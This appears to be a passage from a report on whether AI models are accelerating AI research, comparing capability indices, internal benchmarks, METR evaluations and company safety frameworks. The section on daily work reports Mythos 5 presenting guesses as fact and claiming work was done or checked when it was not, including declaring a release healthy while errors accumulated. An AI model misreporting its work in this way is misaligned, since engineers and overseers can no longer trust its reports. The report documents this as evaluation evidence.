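| Mythos 5.1 | September | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

The gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 fits the old pace almost exactly. At 13.6 points a year, the index should rise by 2.3 points in the nine weeks between them, and it rose by 2.4. But a doubled pace would have given 4.7 points, and the scores are too uncertain to tell these apart. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −3 to 8 points. (The two models share many benchmarks, so the true interval is probably somewhat narrower.)

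The September results are more informative. Anthropic recalculates the whole index each time, and in the new version Mythos 5 dropped from 161.29 to 159.46. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points above that. The expected gain would have been 3.1 points at the old pace and 6.3 at double that pace. Two modest gains in a row make a lasting doubling of the pace less likely, but they don't rule out a smaller speed-up.

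The trend could also stay steady while AI contributes a lot. Anthropic wrote in September that its use of recent AI models had been a key factor in keeping up the current pace. If so, the pace might have fallen without AI. This makes the index less useful as a first check, because a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without the trend changing.

### Saturated research tests and their replacements

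Anthropic used to have a more direct check, a set of automated research tasks. A model that failed them probably lacked abilities it would need to speed up research. One task is to make a low-level program run faster, and Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of human work. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up, and Mythos 5 achieved a 431-fold speed-up.

By June, the only task in the set not yet passed was writing a compiler, on which Mythos 5 scored 85.3% against a threshold of 90%. Anthropic still reported the scores for comparison but no longer relied on them. It did not run the tasks for Mythos 5.1.

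These tests could still show differences that a general index misses. In one of them, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are on the same AECI trend line, but Opus 4.7 sped up training 51-fold on average and Opus 4.8 only 33-fold. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, although its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. Direct tests can have hidden flaws too. Anthropic's earlier published figure for Opus 4.7 was 35-fold because the type of processor had varied between runs.

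CoBench, Anthropic's replacement, uses problems from Anthropic's own work. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from before engineers solved a problem, and has to find the problem's root cause. Another model grades the answer against the known cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

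Mythos 5.1 also did slightly worse on CoBench than Claude Opus 5, despite a higher AECI score (161.98 against 160.73). Employees found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work, so its lower CoBench score may be an artifact of the test, perhaps because the model tends to run shorter investigations. The two models' AECI scores are also close enough that a reversal is unsurprising.

CoBench is closer to real research than GPQA is, but it tests only part of the job. It measures how well AI can find out why a training run failed, which is a different skill from deciding which run is worth starting.

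#### METR's tests

METR tested the models before release. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities this way. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

METR gave Mythos 5.1 three tests. In Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, the agent trains a small language model as fast as possible within a limited budget. Sunlight requires open-ended research and a written report. The third test measures how well a model judges conceptual arguments. Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the speedrun but remained below expert level on the other two tests, which require more judgement. METR thought Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks similar to the speedrun.

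METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It suspected that real research depends more than most tests do on foresight and on creating your own feedback. METR also used scores on 212 benchmarks as evidence, but those could not have shown this uneven pattern as clearly as the three tests did.

#### Evidence from daily work

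The most important evidence for Mythos 5 and 5.1 was again how they performed in Anthropic's own research. For Mythos 5, Anthropic examined 886 ordinary uses of a nearly final version. In 41, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it was not. In one case, it checked only one type of error and told an engineer that a new release looked healthy while another type was piling up.

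Such a sample is realistic but hard to turn into a threshold, because human researchers also make mistakes, and the counts do not show how often a person would have made the same ones on the same tasks. The judgement that a model is "not close" to replacing researchers is therefore still partly subjective, as Anthropic acknowledges.

#### Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or write it in a form that a computer can check. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on its speedrun performance and information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

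METR wrote these observations in September, before it finished a separate assessment of research at Anthropic in October. It recommends the October assessment for a broader view, because METR had access to much more internal information for that one. So outside evaluators are also moving from testing a model to studying how a company's research is going.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind judge the same ability

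OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separate what a model can do from how fast research is going. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| Company | What the model can do | How fast research is going |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Dramatic speed-up because of AI, such as a doubling |
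| OpenAI, "High" | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI use has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

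The companies could therefore judge the same model differently. A model that doubled the pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's higher threshold, a fivefold speed-up. It might well cross OpenAI's lower threshold long before it could replace a whole research team.

For these judgements, OpenAI has relied on shortened versions of PaperBench and MLE-bench, and Google DeepMind on RE-Bench. These direct tests avoid having to infer research ability from general knowledge, but they have the same problem as Anthropic's old task set. Once a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro beats the expert reference on RE-Bench, an even higher score is little help in judging whether it could run a research project lasting months.

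### Objections to the slope test

#### The scale has no natural unit

A doubling in a general index's growth rate means that AI ability is growing twice as fast only if every index point represents the same amount of ability, and nobody knows whether that is true. The size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve that the index uses to turn benchmark scores into abilities, and other curves may fit the data about as well.

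Suppose four models are released a year apart and score 130, 140, 150 and 170. Progress seems to have doubled in speed in the last year. If each point above 150 counted half as much, the last score would be 160 and the speed-up would disappear, but the models would stay in the same order. The data can hardly show which scale is better if few benchmarks are hard enough to measure models above 150.

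The choice of benchmarks can also distort the trend. When reasoning models appeared, researchers built many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. Adding such tests can make new models look further ahead of older ones. The same problem could affect METR's time horizons, because its short tasks may separate models less sharply than its longer ones do. The 2024 speed-ups in both the ECI and time horizons may therefore share a cause in the tests, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of faster progress.

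Removing groups of benchmarks, as Anthropic did, helps with the second problem but not with the choice of curve. Comparing companies could help with both. If the scale is stretched above a certain score, every company's progress should seem to speed up when its models pass that score, whereas a real speedup in one company's research should steepen only that company's trend.

The objection applies equally to reassuring results. Anthropic's finding that progress continued at the old pace with Mythos 5 also depends on a one-point gain meaning the same near 160 as near 140. The finding that Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview is more secure because it depends only on the order of the models' scores.

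#### Outsiders cannot check internal benchmarks

Anyone can apply the method to public scores, but most of the AECI's benchmarks are private. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic trained its models on similar tasks or how much a different set of benchmarks would change the slope. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest source of uncertainty. It also keeps many of its other indicators of research speed secret.

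Questions in private benchmarks are less likely to leak into training data. Outside reviewers can also see some of what the public cannot, but they are not always fully independent. METR's work on Mythos 5.2 was unpaid, and METR approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary first.

#### A slope changes only after research has sped up

A speed-up in AI research can affect the index only after a company has done the research, trained a model and tested it. Even then, one new score is not enough to show the speed-up. With errors as large as those for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, if the pace of progress doubled, it would take nearly five months for the gain to clearly exceed what the old trend would have produced. Anthropic acknowledges that its other measures lag too and that it would struggle to detect a very recent speed-up.

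The company could get an earlier answer by running an internal experiment. It could choose at random which research projects may use its newest model, give all projects the same computing power, and compare how long they take to reach a useful result. It would need many projects because they differ a lot. It would also have to check how many of the results improved the next model, because finishing projects faster does not necessarily speed up progress.

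### When a general score is enough

Which evidence to use depends on the decision. The four-point rule in the table comes from the earlier comparison of ECI with PostTrainBench, so it applies to the public ECI, not Anthropic's version.

| Decision | Is a general score enough? | What else to use |
|---|---|---|
| Which new models to put through an expensive research test | Yes, for most models | Also test models with special training in research tasks, whatever their general score |
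| Which of two models is better at research, more than four ECI points apart | Usually | A direct test if the kind of research is unusual or the scaffolds differ |
| Which of two models is better at research, less than four ECI points apart | No | Several runs of the same research test, with the same scaffold and budget |
| Whether a model can carry out a specific kind of research task | No | A direct test of that kind of task that current models have not saturated |
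| Whether a model could replace researchers | No | Open-ended projects lasting weeks, and a sample of its real work compared with people's |
| Whether AI is already speeding up research | No, but a steeper slope is a reason to investigate | Experiments with and without AI, and records of research results, staff and computing power |
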